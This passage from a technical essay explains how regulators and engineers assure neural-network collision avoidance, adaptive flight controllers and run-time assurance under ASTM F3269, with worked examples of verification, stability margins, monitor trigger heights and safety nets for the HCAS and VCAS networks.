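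Simulation could still miss a bad answer between the tested points. In 2017 researchers at Stanford published Reluplex, a program that can prove a statement about every input within a given range. Each neuron in these networks either passes on its input or outputs zero, so 300 neurons have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Within any one combination, the network is a linear formula. Reluplex avoids checking every combination by splitting a problem into cases only when it must. It proved, for example, that when an intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the drone, the networks it checked never rate "clear of conflict" as the best option.

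That proof covers one decision, but whether the aircraft collide depends on a sequence of decisions, since each turn changes the geometry used as the network's next input. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) analysed such sequences and verified safety for two simplified systems inspired by early versions of ACAS Xa and ACAS Xu.

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) worked backwards from collisions and found that the aircraft could reach them from a safe start, even with perfect sensors, instant and ideal turns, and an intruder that only flies straight. Their result applies to the prototype's neural networks and doesn't show that the logic in DO-386 is unsafe. They also didn't measure how often collisions would occur, so the networks could have a good risk ratio and still fail from some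 starting positions. But the result does show that proofs about single decisions, however many, are not enough to rule out a collision.

*Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) makes the problem easier by adding a step to the design that rounds sensor readings to the table's grid points before they reach the network. The network can then receive only a finite list of inputs, and a computer can check every one. The rounding loses some detail in the readings.

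In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) compress the tables without using networks. A binary decision diagram stores a table as a series of yes-or-no questions about the bits of the input. It merges branches that lead to the same answers and preserves every entry exactly. To check a safety property, a program builds a diagram of all the states that violate it and checks whether that diagram is empty. If an exact table can fit into the available memory, the original reason for using a network no longer applies.

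### Why a camera has no table

A developer who wants to use a network for ACAS Xu can require the network to choose the same advisory as the table at every grid point. This requirement is unusually strong, and a tester can check it completely. The text of an ACAS Xa standard on GlobalSpec allows a manufacturer to depart from some requirements if it provides evidence of equivalent performance and the equipment still coordinates properly with other aircraft.

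Exact agreement with the table may be stricter than necessary. Where the table gives left and right turns penalties of 300 and 301 points, choosing the wrong one hardly matters. But a network that agrees with the table in 99% of states could still make all its errors where they do the most harm. A better requirement might be that the network never chooses an action whose penalty is more than 20 points above the lowest in the table for that state. The developer would still need to simulate whole encounters, because a network that switched between left and right every second could meet this limit at each step without moving the aircraft out of the way.

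All of this is possible because a few numbers describe an encounter, and the probabilities and costs define the best action for each state. Nobody has a formula for determining which of the traffic camera's images contain an aircraft, and if one existed, it could replace the network. The camera's developers can therefore test the network only against a sample of labelled images.

Even a network that agrees perfectly with the table copies the table's mistakes, including any that come from wrong assumptions about how intruders fly. A camera system trained on bad labels learns their errors in the same way.

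A drone that must avoid a glider without a transponder faces both problems. ACAS X can use tracks from radar or cameras, but even the best table cannot help if the camera never detects the glider. Performance requirements can cover detection. RTCA's minutes of June 2025 describe a European detect-and-avoid standard, then in preparation, that would test how equipment performs instead of whether it conforms to specified code.

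Such a requirement for the camera could start from the well-clear zone. Suppose a glider and a drone close at 200 knots, or 338 feet per second, and the drone needs 30 seconds to turn away before the glider comes within 2,200 feet. The camera must then detect the glider at about 2,200 + 30 × 338 = 12,340 feet, or 2 nautical miles. The requirement would also need to limit the rate of missed detections, and the developer would have to show that the camera stays within that limit on representative encounters.

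## Flight controls that adapt, and models that change after approval

An adaptive controller can change its settings during a flight, unlike the ACAS X tables or the weights of a frozen network, which are the same on every flight. Engineers have worked on such controllers since at least the 1960s, and the simplest are small enough to analyse by hand.

Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues (2016), in *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (FAA-sponsored study TC-16/4), call a controller adaptive only if it refines its parameters using feedback about its own performance. Gain scheduling, which many aircraft use, does not meet this definition. The controller looks up its settings in a table according to speed and altitude. Engineers calculate every entry beforehand and can test each one.

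### A roll controller that corrects itself

In model-reference adaptive control, engineers specify a reference model of how the aircraft should respond to a command. The controller compares the aircraft's actual response with the model's and changes its own parameters to reduce the difference.

Suppose a pilot commands a roll rate r, in degrees per second, and the controller moves the ailerons by u = k × r, where k is its only adjustable parameter. The aircraft's roll rate p follows

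dp/dt = −2p + b × u.

The first term is the air's resistance to rolling, and b is the effectiveness of the ailerons. On the undamaged aircraft b is 2, so with k = 1 the roll rate settles at the commanded value. The reference model describes that aircraft:

dp_m/dt = −2p_m + 2r.

The error is e = p − p_m, and the update law is

dk/dt = −γ × e × r,

where γ sets how fast the controller adapts. If the aircraft rolls too slowly in response to a positive command, e is negative and k rises.

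Suppose damage halves b to 1 and the pilot commands 10 degrees per second. With k fixed at 1, the aircraft would reach only 5 degrees per second. The table shows what happens with γ = 0.02 and an update every tenth of a second.

| Time (s) | Intended roll rate | Actual roll rate | Error | k |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 1.8 | −1.8 | 1.02 |
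| 0.3 | 4.9 | 2.5 | −2.4 | 1.06 |
| 1.0 | 8.9 | 5.6 | −3.3 | 1.50 |
| 2.0 | 9.9 | 8.8 | −1.1 | 1.97 |
| 3.0 | 10.0 | 10.1 | 0.1 | 2.06 |

At 0.2 seconds, for example, the error is −1.8, so the next update adds 0.1 × 0.02 × 1.8 × 10 = 0.036 to k. After three seconds, k is close to 2, the value that compensates for the damage, even though the controller received no information about what had broken.

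Engineers can prove that this works without simulating every case. They define a quantity that combines the two things that are wrong, the error and the distance of k from its ideal value:

V = e²/2 + (k − 2)²/(2γ).

V cannot be negative, and substituting the equations above shows that it changes at a rate of −2e². V therefore never grows, and the error goes to zero. This argument, called a Lyapunov proof, holds for any positive γ and any size of command, but it assumes that the equations are exact and that signals arrive without delay.

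### Gain and phase margins

Flight-control specifications usually measure stability by how wrong the engineers' model could be before the aircraft became unstable. *An Introduction to Disk Margins* (2020) defines the two classical measures. The gain margin is how far the strength of the response can rise or fall before control becomes unstable. The phase margin is how far the response can shift in its cycle before the same happens, typically because of a lag. A gain margin of 6 decibels (dB) allows the strength to double, and a phase margin of 45° allows an extra lag of one eighth of a cycle.

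For piloted military aircraft, the general specification is SAE International's *AS94900A Vehicle Management Systems* (2018). The older military specification, the Department of Defense's *Flight Control Systems* (2008), has been inactive for new designs since April 2008 and directs users to AS94900. The contents list of AS94900 includes a table of gain and phase margin requirements. SAE sells the standard, but an openly available paper, *A Domain-Knowledge-Aided Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Flight Control Design* (2019), describes a gain margin above 6 dB and a phase margin above 45° as typical design criteria.

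SAE International's *ARP94910 Aerospace* (2012) is a separate guide for unmanned military aircraft. It recommends how to specify their flight controls, including how to choose an appropriate level of capability. Because it is a recommended practice, a buyer who wants a particular margin has to put the figure in the contract.

Engineers define these margins for linear, fixed controllers. In a linear system, doubling the command doubles the response, so one margin applies to both small and large commands. In a fixed system, the parameters in flight are the ones the engineers analysed. A scheduled controller meets both conditions at each entry in its table, so engineers calculate its margins entry by entry. *Overcoming Fundamental Control Limitations in Powered Descent Flight* (2026) does this for a vehicle steered by fins and a swivelling engine. The baseline controller met its nominal requirements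 over most of the flight, but its margin fell below 6 dB for the fins in one region and for the engine in another.

Theory guarantees stability margins for some fixed controllers. *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026) analyses controllers for an unwanted rolling oscillation, including one designed with a standard optimal-control method. At every design point, this method guarantees a phase margin of at least 60° and that the system stays stable if the strength of each control input falls by up to half or grows without limit.

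### One controller, two margins

The adaptive roll controller is nonlinear and changes over time, because its update law multiplies the error by the command. While the command is steady, however, the adaptation behaves like a linear feedback loop of strength γ × b × r², so its margins can be calculated. The last column below gives the time-delay margin, which is the longest delay that can be added to the loop before it becomes unstable.

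| Roll command | Loop strength | Phase margin | Time-delay margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 degrees per second | 2 | 66° | 1.26 s |
| 40 degrees per second | 32 | 20° | 0.064 s |

The controller comfortably meets the 45° criterion for a gentle roll but fails it for a brisk one, even though the software and γ are the same. Its upper gain margin is infinite in both cases, so the 6 dB criterion would not reveal the problem. If the sensors and actuators together added a 0.1-second delay, the brisk roll would start a growing oscillation. The Lyapunov proof holds for commands of any size but does not account for this delay.

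Changing the update law to divide each update by 1 + r²/100 fixes this particular fault. The loop strength then stays below 2 for every steady command, and the time-delay margin stays above 1.26 seconds, but the controller adapts half as strongly to a command of 10 degrees per second.

Sensor noise causes a different fault. Many adaptive controllers also adjust how strongly they react to the measured roll rate, and they calculate each adjustment by multiplying the error by the measured rate. Noise appears in both, so the product contains the noise squared, which is never negative. The setting that controls this reaction can drift in one direction during an hour of level flight and be badly wrong when the pilot next turns. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend a dead band, which stops the adaptation when the signals are too small to be informative.

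### What a time-delay test can show

Time-delay margin is a popular substitute for phase margin because engineers can measure it without a linear model, by adding delay in a simulator until control is lost. *A Domain-Knowledge-Aided Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach* used this method on a learned autopilot, increasing the delay before the actuator until the loop became unstable. The researchers calculated the phase margin as 360 × f × delay, where f is the frequency of the resulting oscillation. An oscillation of one cycle per second that starts at a delay of 0.125 seconds gives a margin of 45°. They found the gain margin by raising an extra gain in the same way, and report that the autopilot met the criteria for both margins at heights of 6, 8 and 10 kilometres.

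A controller can look more robust than it is when its delay tolerance is given in seconds. In an example from *Stability Margins of CBF-QP Safety Filters* (2026) on the rolling and yawing of a mid-size aircraft, the baseline controller tolerates an extra delay of 1.09 seconds but has a phase margin of only 2.88°. The critical oscillation takes about 136 seconds per cycle, so 2.88° of it lasts more than a second. A small error in the model could still use up the margin without any added delay.

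A delay test of an adaptive controller covers only the commands the engineers tried and the parameter values the controller had reached at the time. Testing the roll controller at 10 degrees per second would give a result of 1.26 seconds but no warning of what happens at 40 degrees per second. Engineers can test many commands and starting values of k, but a controller with 20 parameters would have far too many combinations to test.

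Civil rules do not use these margins. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that the US regulations describe stability in terms a test pilot can demonstrate. For instance, after a disturbance, a large aeroplane's rapid pitching motion must be heavily damped. That wording does not exclude an adaptive controller, but a test flight demonstrates damping only for the parameters the controller had during that flight.

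### What the FAA's study found

TC-16/4 had two phases. NASA's Langley Research Center surveyed adaptive methods and collected more than 200 references. Honeywell, an avionics manufacturer, then examined ARP4754A, ARP4761, DO-178B and DO-178C. It found adaptive systems too varied to assess as a group, so it worked through the DO-178C objectives for one example, a flight controller that compares the aircraft's response with a model and calculates new parameters. The new parameters take effect only after a trigger, such as a pilot's command or a detected failure.

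The main difficulty is deciding what a test should show. Even one parameter confined to a narrow range can take infinitely many values, so engineers cannot test them all. They also may not know the correct output for a test, because it depends on what the controller has learned so far. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that testing is hopeless unless analysis guides it, and that software assurance cannot make an adaptive system safe without prior work at the system level.

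They propose five safety objectives for that work:

1. During development, show that the adaptation is stable and settles quickly enough.
2. Check in flight that this remains true, and recover if it does not.
3. Let the adaptive part control the aircraft only when appropriate.
4. Prevent dangerous jolts when it switches on or off.
5. Stop it from adapting to noise or drifting away from a good solution.

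The developer would build a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, and derive from it requirements such as a permitted range for each parameter. DO-178C and its supplements would then apply to the software, and verification would rely more on mathematical proof and less on tests. On this view, the existing regulatory framework needs no major change.

Two of the techniques this approach needs did not exist in 2016. Software testers divide inputs into groups that a program treats alike and test a few from each group, but nobody had an equivalent method for the values a controller might learn. There was also no counterpart to structural coverage to measure how much of the range of those values the tests had covered. Honeywell ran out of resources before finishing its table of DO-178C objectives, and nobody had tried the method on a real system, so the finding that the framework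 is adequate is still a well-argued hypothesis.

The roll controller also shows why a permitted range is not enough. Suppose a requirement keeps k between 0.5 and 2.5. The aircraft is stable with k fixed at any value in that range. But with a command of 40 degrees per second and a delay of 0.1 seconds, the update law would still drive k back and forth, and the range would limit the size of the oscillation but not stop it. Wilkinson and colleagues also suggest limiting the inputs the controller learns from, which would help here because the large command causes the oscillation.

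Providing a safe fallback may be even harder. A system that adapts only to save fuel can return to a fixed value in the middle of the permitted range when something goes wrong. But if a system has changed the flight controls to cope with a damaged wing, Wilkinson and colleagues warn that there may be no safe baseline to return to, because the original settings suited the undamaged aircraft. The safety case may then depend entirely on proofs completed before flight. They see promise in L1 adaptive control, a design method that separates the speed of adaptation from the robustness of the controller, but its guarantees also depend on assumptions that engineers must validate.

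### Flight experience

One of the three X-15 rocket-powered research aircraft had an early adaptive controller, which kept its gain as high as it could without causing a sustained oscillation. On 15 November 1967, this aircraft drifted off its heading near the top of its climb and entered a spin at about five times the speed of sound. The pilot, Michael Adams, recovered from the spin, but the controller then went into a sustained pitching oscillation and failed to lower its gain as the aircraft fell into denser air. The aircraft broke up, killing Adams.

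The controller was not the only cause. An electrical disturbance occurred earlier in the flight, and investigators thought that Adams had misread an instrument and might have had vertigo. The accident still shows a weakness of fixed parameter limits. A high gain was appropriate in the thin air at the top of the flight, so a single permitted range would have had to allow it lower down as well, where it was dangerous.

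Later examples mostly involved weapons or aircraft with nobody on board. Wilkinson and colleagues list Boeing's use of adaptive control in a guided bomb, NASA's flights of L1 control on a small unmanned model of an airliner, and Rockwell Collins's demonstration on a small unmanned F/A-18. No commercial aircraft had used controllers of this type by 2016. The flights are good evidence that adaptation can work, but weaker evidence about airliners, because a research team can accept losing a model.

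### New versions of a frozen model

The traffic camera's network changes only when its developer releases a new version, and aviation already has a process for such changes. Under ARP4754A, as Wilkinson and colleagues summarise it, the developer analyses how a modification affects the original safety assessments, updates this analysis after verification, and checks that the change has not introduced adverse effects. Configuration control records which version each aircraft carries.

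The FAA's July 2024 roadmap applies the same logic to learned AI. A developer may record data in service and use them for further training, but each new version must go through safety assurance. The agency acknowledges that this limits how often developers can release updates, and it wants assurance methods to include checks proportionate to each revision. If operating conditions move outside the range considered at approval, the aircraft's continued operational safety programme handles this as it would for any other equipment.

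Deciding what is proportionate is difficult because a new version can perform better on average and still fail where the old one succeeded. Suppose the old network missed 100 of 10,000 test encounters and the new one misses 60. It might have corrected 70 of the old misses and introduced 30 new ones. If those 30 are mostly helicopters at dusk, an air ambulance service could be worse off. An impact analysis for a trained model therefore needs to compare the two versions encounter by encounter and condition by condition.

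Frequent retraining also weakens the statistical evidence from testing. A network that misses an average of one encounter in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing a 3,000-encounter test without an error. If a developer trains 20 such networks and gives each a fresh test, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A regulator who sees only the successful version would be misled, so the developer should have to report every attempt.

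### Systems that go on learning

Configuration control breaks down when each aircraft learns on its own. 500 aircraft that start with the same network could have 500 different networks a week later, and no engineer would have examined any of them. After an accident, investigators would need the exact weights at the moment of the failure, and the manufacturer would have to work out which of the other 499 aircraft had learned the same mistake.

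The FAA accepts in the roadmap that nobody can qualify each version of such a system. Assurance would have to cover the learning process or be part of it, and new regulations might be needed, such as active performance monitoring or recurrent certification. The agency gives this work a lower priority than assurance of learned systems. In 2024 it expected methods for learning systems to remain at the discovery stage for more than three years, while methods for highly critical learned systems might be ready in three to five years. SAE and EUROCAE made a similar choice when they left online learning out of the first edition of ARP6983 / ED-324.

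The FAA's planned milestones reflect that priority. It scheduled two draft policies for late 2024, one asking applicants to disclose early that they use AI and the other listing points to discuss with the agency. Papers setting out stable policy for particular uses, based on experience with individual projects, were to follow in early 2026. The plan gave no date for advisory circulars, and none of these documents was specifically for learning systems. In 2026, FAA-sponsored researchers published the two reports on assurance techniques and the Overarching Properties, a framework that the roadmap had identified as a possible route for learned AI.

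### What practitioners want after approval

*Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026), a study from the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg, combines a review of standards with interviews of six practitioners. The interviewees included an avionics engineer, a certification specialist, a safety practitioner and a machine-learning engineer, with roughly 8 to 25 years of experience. All six said existing standards assume deterministic behaviour and give no specific guidance on adaptive AI. Interviewees also worried about the lack of oversight after deployment and wanted continuous verification or re-certification of learning models. One proposed a permanent "assurance auditor", and another advised starting with learned systems to build confidence.

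The study drew on six people recruited through professional networks, so it cannot show how widespread these views are, though their concern about oversight is consistent with the gap the FAA describes. The study itself proposes monitoring at three levels. At item level, developers would look for falling performance and for drift, meaning input data that no longer resemble the training data. At system level, people would watch highly critical operations and step in if necessary. At aircraft level, operators would pool results across the fleet. Findings could lead to retraining, a design change or a report to the regulator.

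The proposal is sensible as an outline, but nobody has tried it in practice, and the study leaves numerical criteria for performance and robustness to later research. Without those criteria, two operators could see the same decline and reasonably disagree about whether to ground the system.

### What a standard would have to fix in advance

A regulator who approves a system that will change is approving every version it could become, so a standard would have to settle four things before the first flight.

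The first is the allowed range of change. For a controller, this can be a range for each parameter that varies with speed and air density, which would address the problem the X-15 exposed. For a network, the limits need to apply to behaviour rather than to individual weights, because changing a single weight can suppress a warning where it is needed, as it did in the two-neuron example. A standard might require each new version to detect every encounter in a protected test set that the approved version detected, and might require that the miss rate not rise in any listed condition.

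The update rule needs the same scrutiny as the range. For the roll controller, this means fixing γ, the division that restrains large commands, the dead band and the events that allow adaptation to start. For a network retrained on the ground, it means fixing the training program, how new data are selected and labelled, and the number of attempts before a release. A network that learns in flight also needs a source of correct answers. The traffic camera could learn from aircraft whose transponders report their positions, but when it misses a glider without a transponder, nothing corrects the error. The network could get better at finding airliners while its performance on gliders declined unnoticed.

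Monitoring has the same blind spot, and it takes time to detect a decline. Suppose the fleet meets 200 aircraft with transponders a day and the camera normally misses one in 1,000, or six a month. If an update made misses ten times as common, operators would see about two a day and notice within days. If it only doubled them, operators would see about 12 in a month, just enough to stand out from chance. A standard would have to state how large a decline monitoring must detect, how soon, and who must then act. Run-time monitors of the kind ASTM F3269 describes can react within a flight, but only to dangers they can measure.

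The last item is the return to an earlier version, which can be dangerous if it is abrupt. If the roll controller went straight from k = 2 to k = 1 during a turn, the damaged aircraft would lose half its roll rate. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest fading from one controller to the other. The traffic camera could wait until landing to switch back, but the old network would still have the faults that the update had corrected. If the update had enabled the network to recognise white gliders, the operator might have to avoid gliding areas until a better version was ready, and the standard would have to require the developer to write that restriction before releasing the update.

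## Run-time assurance: ASTM F3269

A developer who cannot prove how a trained network will behave may still be able to prove that the aircraft will stay within safe limits whatever the network does. In run-time assurance (RTA), the network controls the aircraft under a trusted monitor, and a trusted backup takes over if the aircraft is about to cross a limit.

Run-time assurance predates the current interest in machine learning. Control engineers proposed it in 1998 as the Simplex architecture, according to *ASTM F3269*, an account of the standard's second edition by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who worked on that edition. ASTM published the first edition in 2017. The current one, F3269-21, is titled *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*. ASTM developed the standard for drones but expects parts of it may suit crewed aircraft and ground systems.

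One of its examples is a ground collision avoidance system like the one on US Air Force F-16s. The system predicts escape paths and compares them with a digital map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, an autopilot takes control, pulls up, and returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear. The pilot is the component that nobody can fully assure in this example, because they might be disoriented or unconscious.

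### The parts and their assurance levels

F3269-21 calls the untrusted component the complex function. The term covers any hardware or software that has not gone through accepted aviation assurance, so even a simple altimeter from a car-parts supplier would qualify.

| Part | What it does | Needs the full assurance level? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complex function | Does the job in normal operation, such as steering the drone | No |
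| Input manager | Checks data before the other trusted parts use them | Yes |
| Safety monitor | Detects behaviour that is leading towards a limit and selects who has control | Yes |
| Switch | Passes on commands from the selected source and no other | Yes |
| Recovery function | Produces commands that keep the aircraft within its limits | Yes |

The input manager checks each value on its own and would reject, for example, a compass heading of 400°. It also compares measurements with one another. If the altimeter shows a drop of 50 metres in one second while the accelerometers show a steady hover, at least one of these readings is wrong.

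The full level is the level the complex function would have needed without RTA. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that if a failure of that function could be catastrophic, the trusted parts need level A. The developer therefore works as rigorously as before, but on components that can be much simpler than a neural network. The recovery function may fly slowly or waste fuel, as long as it is safe wherever the complex function operates.

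The monitor uses two boundaries. The aircraft must never cross the outer limit, and if it does, the RTA system has failed. The inner boundary is the trigger threshold, where the recovery function takes over. The aircraft can safely cross this threshold many times, provided it never reaches the outer limit.

### What changed in the second edition

The first edition, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), assumed that the monitor would watch the aircraft's state. In F3269-21, the monitor can also watch the complex function's output, so it can reject a dangerous command before the aircraft responds. The new edition also allows several monitors, with an arbitrator to settle conflicts between them, and requires the designer to determine where the protection is effective.

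Some requirements became weaker. The 2017 version required the manufacturer to separate the complex function from the monitor, switch and recovery function, and to consider common-mode failures, in which one fault disables several parts, when deciding how to separate them. F3269-21 only recommends separation, and none of its numbered requirements mentions common-mode failures. These changes seem to be one result of the working group's aim to write performance-based requirements that would leave designers free to choose their own implementation.

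F3269-21 also sets no numerical limits for an aircraft. It requires the designer to define safe bounds and a trigger threshold, and recommends specifying an acceptable rate of false alarms. The applicant must derive the figures from a safety assessment, and the regulator must judge them.

### A drone above an altitude floor

Suppose a trained network is flying a drone that must stay above a certain altitude, and the drone is descending at 10 metres per second. The trusted parts take 0.5 seconds to detect the problem, switch to the recovery function and get the motors to respond. The recovery function then slows the descent at half a g, or 4.9 metres per second squared. The altimeter may be wrong by up to 3 metres.

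If v is the descent speed, t the delay, a the deceleration and e the sensor error, the recovery must begin at a measured height above the floor of

h = v × t + v² / (2a) + e.

The drone falls 5 metres during the delay and another 10.2 metres while it slows down. The altimeter could read 3 metres too high, so the trigger has to be 18.2 metres above the floor. Changing one figure at a time shows which affects the trigger height most.

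| Case | Delay | Slowing down | Sensor error | Trigger height |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original figures | 5.0 m | 10.2 m | 3 m | 18.2 m |
| Delay of 1 second | 10.0 m | 10.2 m | 3 m | 23.2 m |
| Recovery at a quarter of a g | 5.0 m | 20.4 m | 3 m | 28.4 m |
| Sensor error of 6 metres | 5.0 m | 10.2 m | 6 m | 21.2 m |
| Descent at 20 metres per second | 10.0 m | 40.8 m | 3 m | 53.8 m |

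Speed has the largest effect because the stopping distance grows with its square. Payload also matters, because a drone needs thrust of 1.5 times its weight to slow down at half a g. A heavy parcel that reduces this ratio to 1.25 would put the drone in the quarter-g row.

A designer who doesn't trust the network has to assume that it will send the most harmful command it can during the half-second delay, while it is still in control. If that command can accelerate the drone downwards at 3 metres per second squared, the drone will be descending at 11.5 metres per second when the recovery begins, and the trigger has to be at about 22 metres rather than 18.2.

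F3269-21 permits thresholds that change in flight. A fixed trigger at 18.2 metres would always keep the drone out of the airspace just above the floor, but a monitor that recalculates the threshold from the current speed would let a drone descending at 2 metres per second continue down to 4.4 metres.

### What the designer no longer has to prove

The formula does not depend on how the network works or how it was trained, so the network could even change during the flight. One of the examples written for F3269-21 is an autopilot that keeps learning in flight, backed up first by a trusted recovery function and then by a human pilot. There is no practical way to verify such an autopilot under DO-178C, but the autopilot's designer could still show that the aircraft will stay above the floor.

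RTA also makes updates easier. F3269-21 aims to let developers upgrade the complex function after approval with few changes to the certification, because the safety argument depends on parts that stay the same.

The quality of the network still matters. Suppose it steers the drone toward its altitude floor once in 100 flight hours, and the trusted parts fail to stop it once in 100,000 attempts. If those failures are independent, the drone drops below the floor once in 10 million flight hours. If an update makes the network err ten times as often, the drone will also drop below the floor ten times as often. F3269-21 therefore advises designers not to use RTA as a substitute for good design of the complex function. The protection also covers only what the monitor measures, so a drone that stays above its altitude floor could still deliver parcels to the wrong house.

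The argument needs two things at every point where the aircraft operates: a monitor that can detect the danger and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. F3269-21 expresses this as

D_RTA = D_M ∩ D_RF,

where D_M is the set of operating points at which at least one monitor works, D_RF is the set at which at least one recovery function works, and D_RTA is the overlap. The designer must use the RTA system only within the overlap. Where there is a gap, Nagarajan and colleagues write, the designer has to develop another monitor or recovery function, or forbid operation there.

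The formula can hide a gap in protection if a designer applies it to all hazards at once. For example, at a particular point the drone might have a monitor only for terrain and a recovery function only for lost radio contact. That point belongs to both sets, but the drone isn't protected against either hazard. Calculating the overlap separately for each hazard avoids this problem.

### Missed aircraft

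An altimeter gives the monitor the drone's height whatever the network does, but the monitor has no equivalent check on the traffic camera's network. If that network misses a white glider, the monitor could detect the miss only if it had other evidence that the glider was there. A trusted device that could always find gliders in the images would make the network unnecessary. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) gives the general rule that a monitor can detect a violation only if it has access to the relevant state.

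Consistency checks catch some false detections. If the network reports an aircraft that moves a kilometre between two images taken a tenth of a second apart, the monitor can reject the report, since no aircraft flies at 10 kilometres per second. But if the network misses an aircraft entirely, the monitor has no report to check.

A second sensor is a partial solution. In the earlier example of a glider closing at 338 feet per second, the camera had to detect it at about 12,340 feet to leave 30 seconds for the turn. Suppose the drone also carries a small, trusted radar that works independently of the camera and detects gliders at 6,000 feet. That leaves only about 11 seconds before the glider comes within 2,200 feet. The drone would need a much sharper turn as its recovery manoeuvre, or it would have to fly more slowly to reduce the closing speed.

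### Flight phases with no safe fallback

A recovery that works at 100 metres may be useless near the ground. Under the altitude formula, even a hovering drone triggers a recovery at 3 metres because of the sensor error, so a drone that treated the ground as its floor could never land. For the last few metres, the designer needs a more accurate sensor and a different limit, perhaps on the speed at touchdown.

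Some recovery functions keep an aircraft safe only for a limited time. A delivery drone can climb away each time it finds a garden unsafe to land in, but its battery will eventually run out. F3269-21 treats the outcome as acceptable if the recovery function keeps the aircraft under control and within its bounds. For this drone, the designer would also have to reserve enough energy to reach a safe landing place, and the monitor would have to trigger before the drone used that reserve.

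What counts as a safe fallback also depends on who is at risk. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a cargo drone studied by the German Aerospace Center (DLR) that ends its flight if it crosses a boundary, to keep it from flying over a populated area. Losing the aircraft is acceptable because nobody is on board and the ground below is nearly empty, but it would not be acceptable with passengers aboard.

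### False alarms

Setting the trigger early gives more protection but interrupts more flights. In F3269-21's ground collision example, pilots regard a system that intervenes too soon as a nuisance, while one that waits too long may let the aircraft cross a safety limit.

Even a small false-alarm rate can cause frequent interruptions because the monitor makes so many checks. Suppose it checks the altitude ten times a second and each check has a one in 100,000 chance of a false alarm. It would make 36,000 checks an hour and interrupt the flight about once every 2.8 hours. Waiting for three bad readings in a row would almost eliminate false alarms from random noise, but it would add 0.2 seconds to the delay, which raises the trigger altitude by 2 metres at a descent speed of 10 metres per second.

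If the network still commands a descent when it regains control, it will set off the monitor again, and control may switch back and forth every few seconds. F3269-21 recommends preventing frequent switching. A designer could return control only when the drone is well above the trigger height, or stop returning it after a third recovery. The 2017 edition advised manufacturers that repeated recoveries in one flight may indicate a fault in the complex function, and recording them would still be useful.

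### Shared sensors

The estimate of one breach of the floor in 10 million hours came from multiplying two probabilities as if the failures were independent. A fault in a shared sensor can cause both failures at once.

Suppose the network and the monitor both use a barometric altimeter, which works out height from air pressure. If the weather changes and the pressure falls by 2.5 hectopascals, the altimeter reads about 21 metres too high. This error causes the network to fly the drone lower, and the monitor does not intervene until the altimeter shows 18.2 metres above the floor. By then the drone is nearly 3 metres below the floor. More careful programming of the monitor would not help, because the error is in its input.

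The input manager might catch the error by comparing the altimeter with satellite positioning, but only if the drone has a second source of height that fails for different reasons. Duplicating the software has the same weakness. *GURU* (2026), which proposes the Simplex pattern for teams of learned agents, refers to experience with digital controls in nuclear plants. The main common-cause concern there is a software fault shared by identical copies, and the established defence is to use different designs. F3269-21 permits monitors that use different methods and inputs, but does not require them.

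### Safety nets for neural networks

A monitor has to judge during the flight whether the network is making a mistake. For a few networks, engineers can find every mistake before take-off. In August 2026, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, did this for simplified collision avoidance systems at DLR. Their method has four steps:

1. Train small networks to reproduce the best advisory at every point in a reference table. The team trained and tested them on the same points, which is normally a mistake, but here the networks only need to memorise the table.
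2. Compare each network's answer with the table at every point.
3. Store the points where the network is wrong, together with the right answers. These stored corrections act as the safety net.
4. In flight, round the aircraft's situation to the nearest point in the table. If that point is among the corrections, use the stored answer, and otherwise use the network's.

The combined system then agrees with the table at every point, however poor the network is. A worse network only needs more corrections and therefore more memory.

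The team built neural networks for HCAS, which gives turning advice, and VCAS, which advises pilots to climb or descend. Both are open-source systems inspired by early versions of ACAS X. In the results below, one MiB is about 1.05 million bytes. I added the last row, which gives the size of a plain table that stores the best advisory for each point in one byte.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
| --- | --- | --- |
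| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Points in the reference table | 2,151,680 | 36,481,185 |
| Average share the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Plain table of best advisories | 2.05 MiB | 34.79 MiB |

Both nets would fit in a current flight management computer with 512 megabytes of memory. Christensen and colleagues compare them with the 4 GiB or more that a table-based ACAS X needs, and report savings of almost three orders of magnitude for HCAS and slightly more than one for VCAS. That comparison is generous because ACAS X is a much larger system. The plain table would use less memory than the net and give the same advisories, since the net also rounds to the nearest point and returns only the best advisory. The team estimates that a more compact format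 would shrink the VCAS net to about 20 MiB, making it smaller than the plain table. The HCAS networks use more memory than the plain table even without their corrections.

The study therefore shows that the method works, but not yet that it saves memory. Nobody has built such a net for the full ACAS Xa or ACAS Xu. HCAS fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second, while the standard covers speeds from 0 to 600 knots. HCAS is divided into 40 parts, and Christensen and colleagues estimate that a full version of ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion points for each. If the networks still got 0.35% of them wrong, each part would need 4.2 million corrections. At 13 bytes each, the smallest size the team calculates for an HCAS correction, the corrections for all 40 parts would take up about 2.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the tables the networks were meant to replace.

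The guarantee also applies only at the points in the table. HCAS has points at distances of 48,000 and 56,000 feet but none between, so it treats an intruder at 51,000 feet as if it were at 48,000. The advisory will match the table's entry for 48,000 feet, but nobody has shown that it is the best one at 51,000. An earlier 2021 version of the method checked whole regions between the points, but only for fixed speeds and a single value of the time to closest approach.

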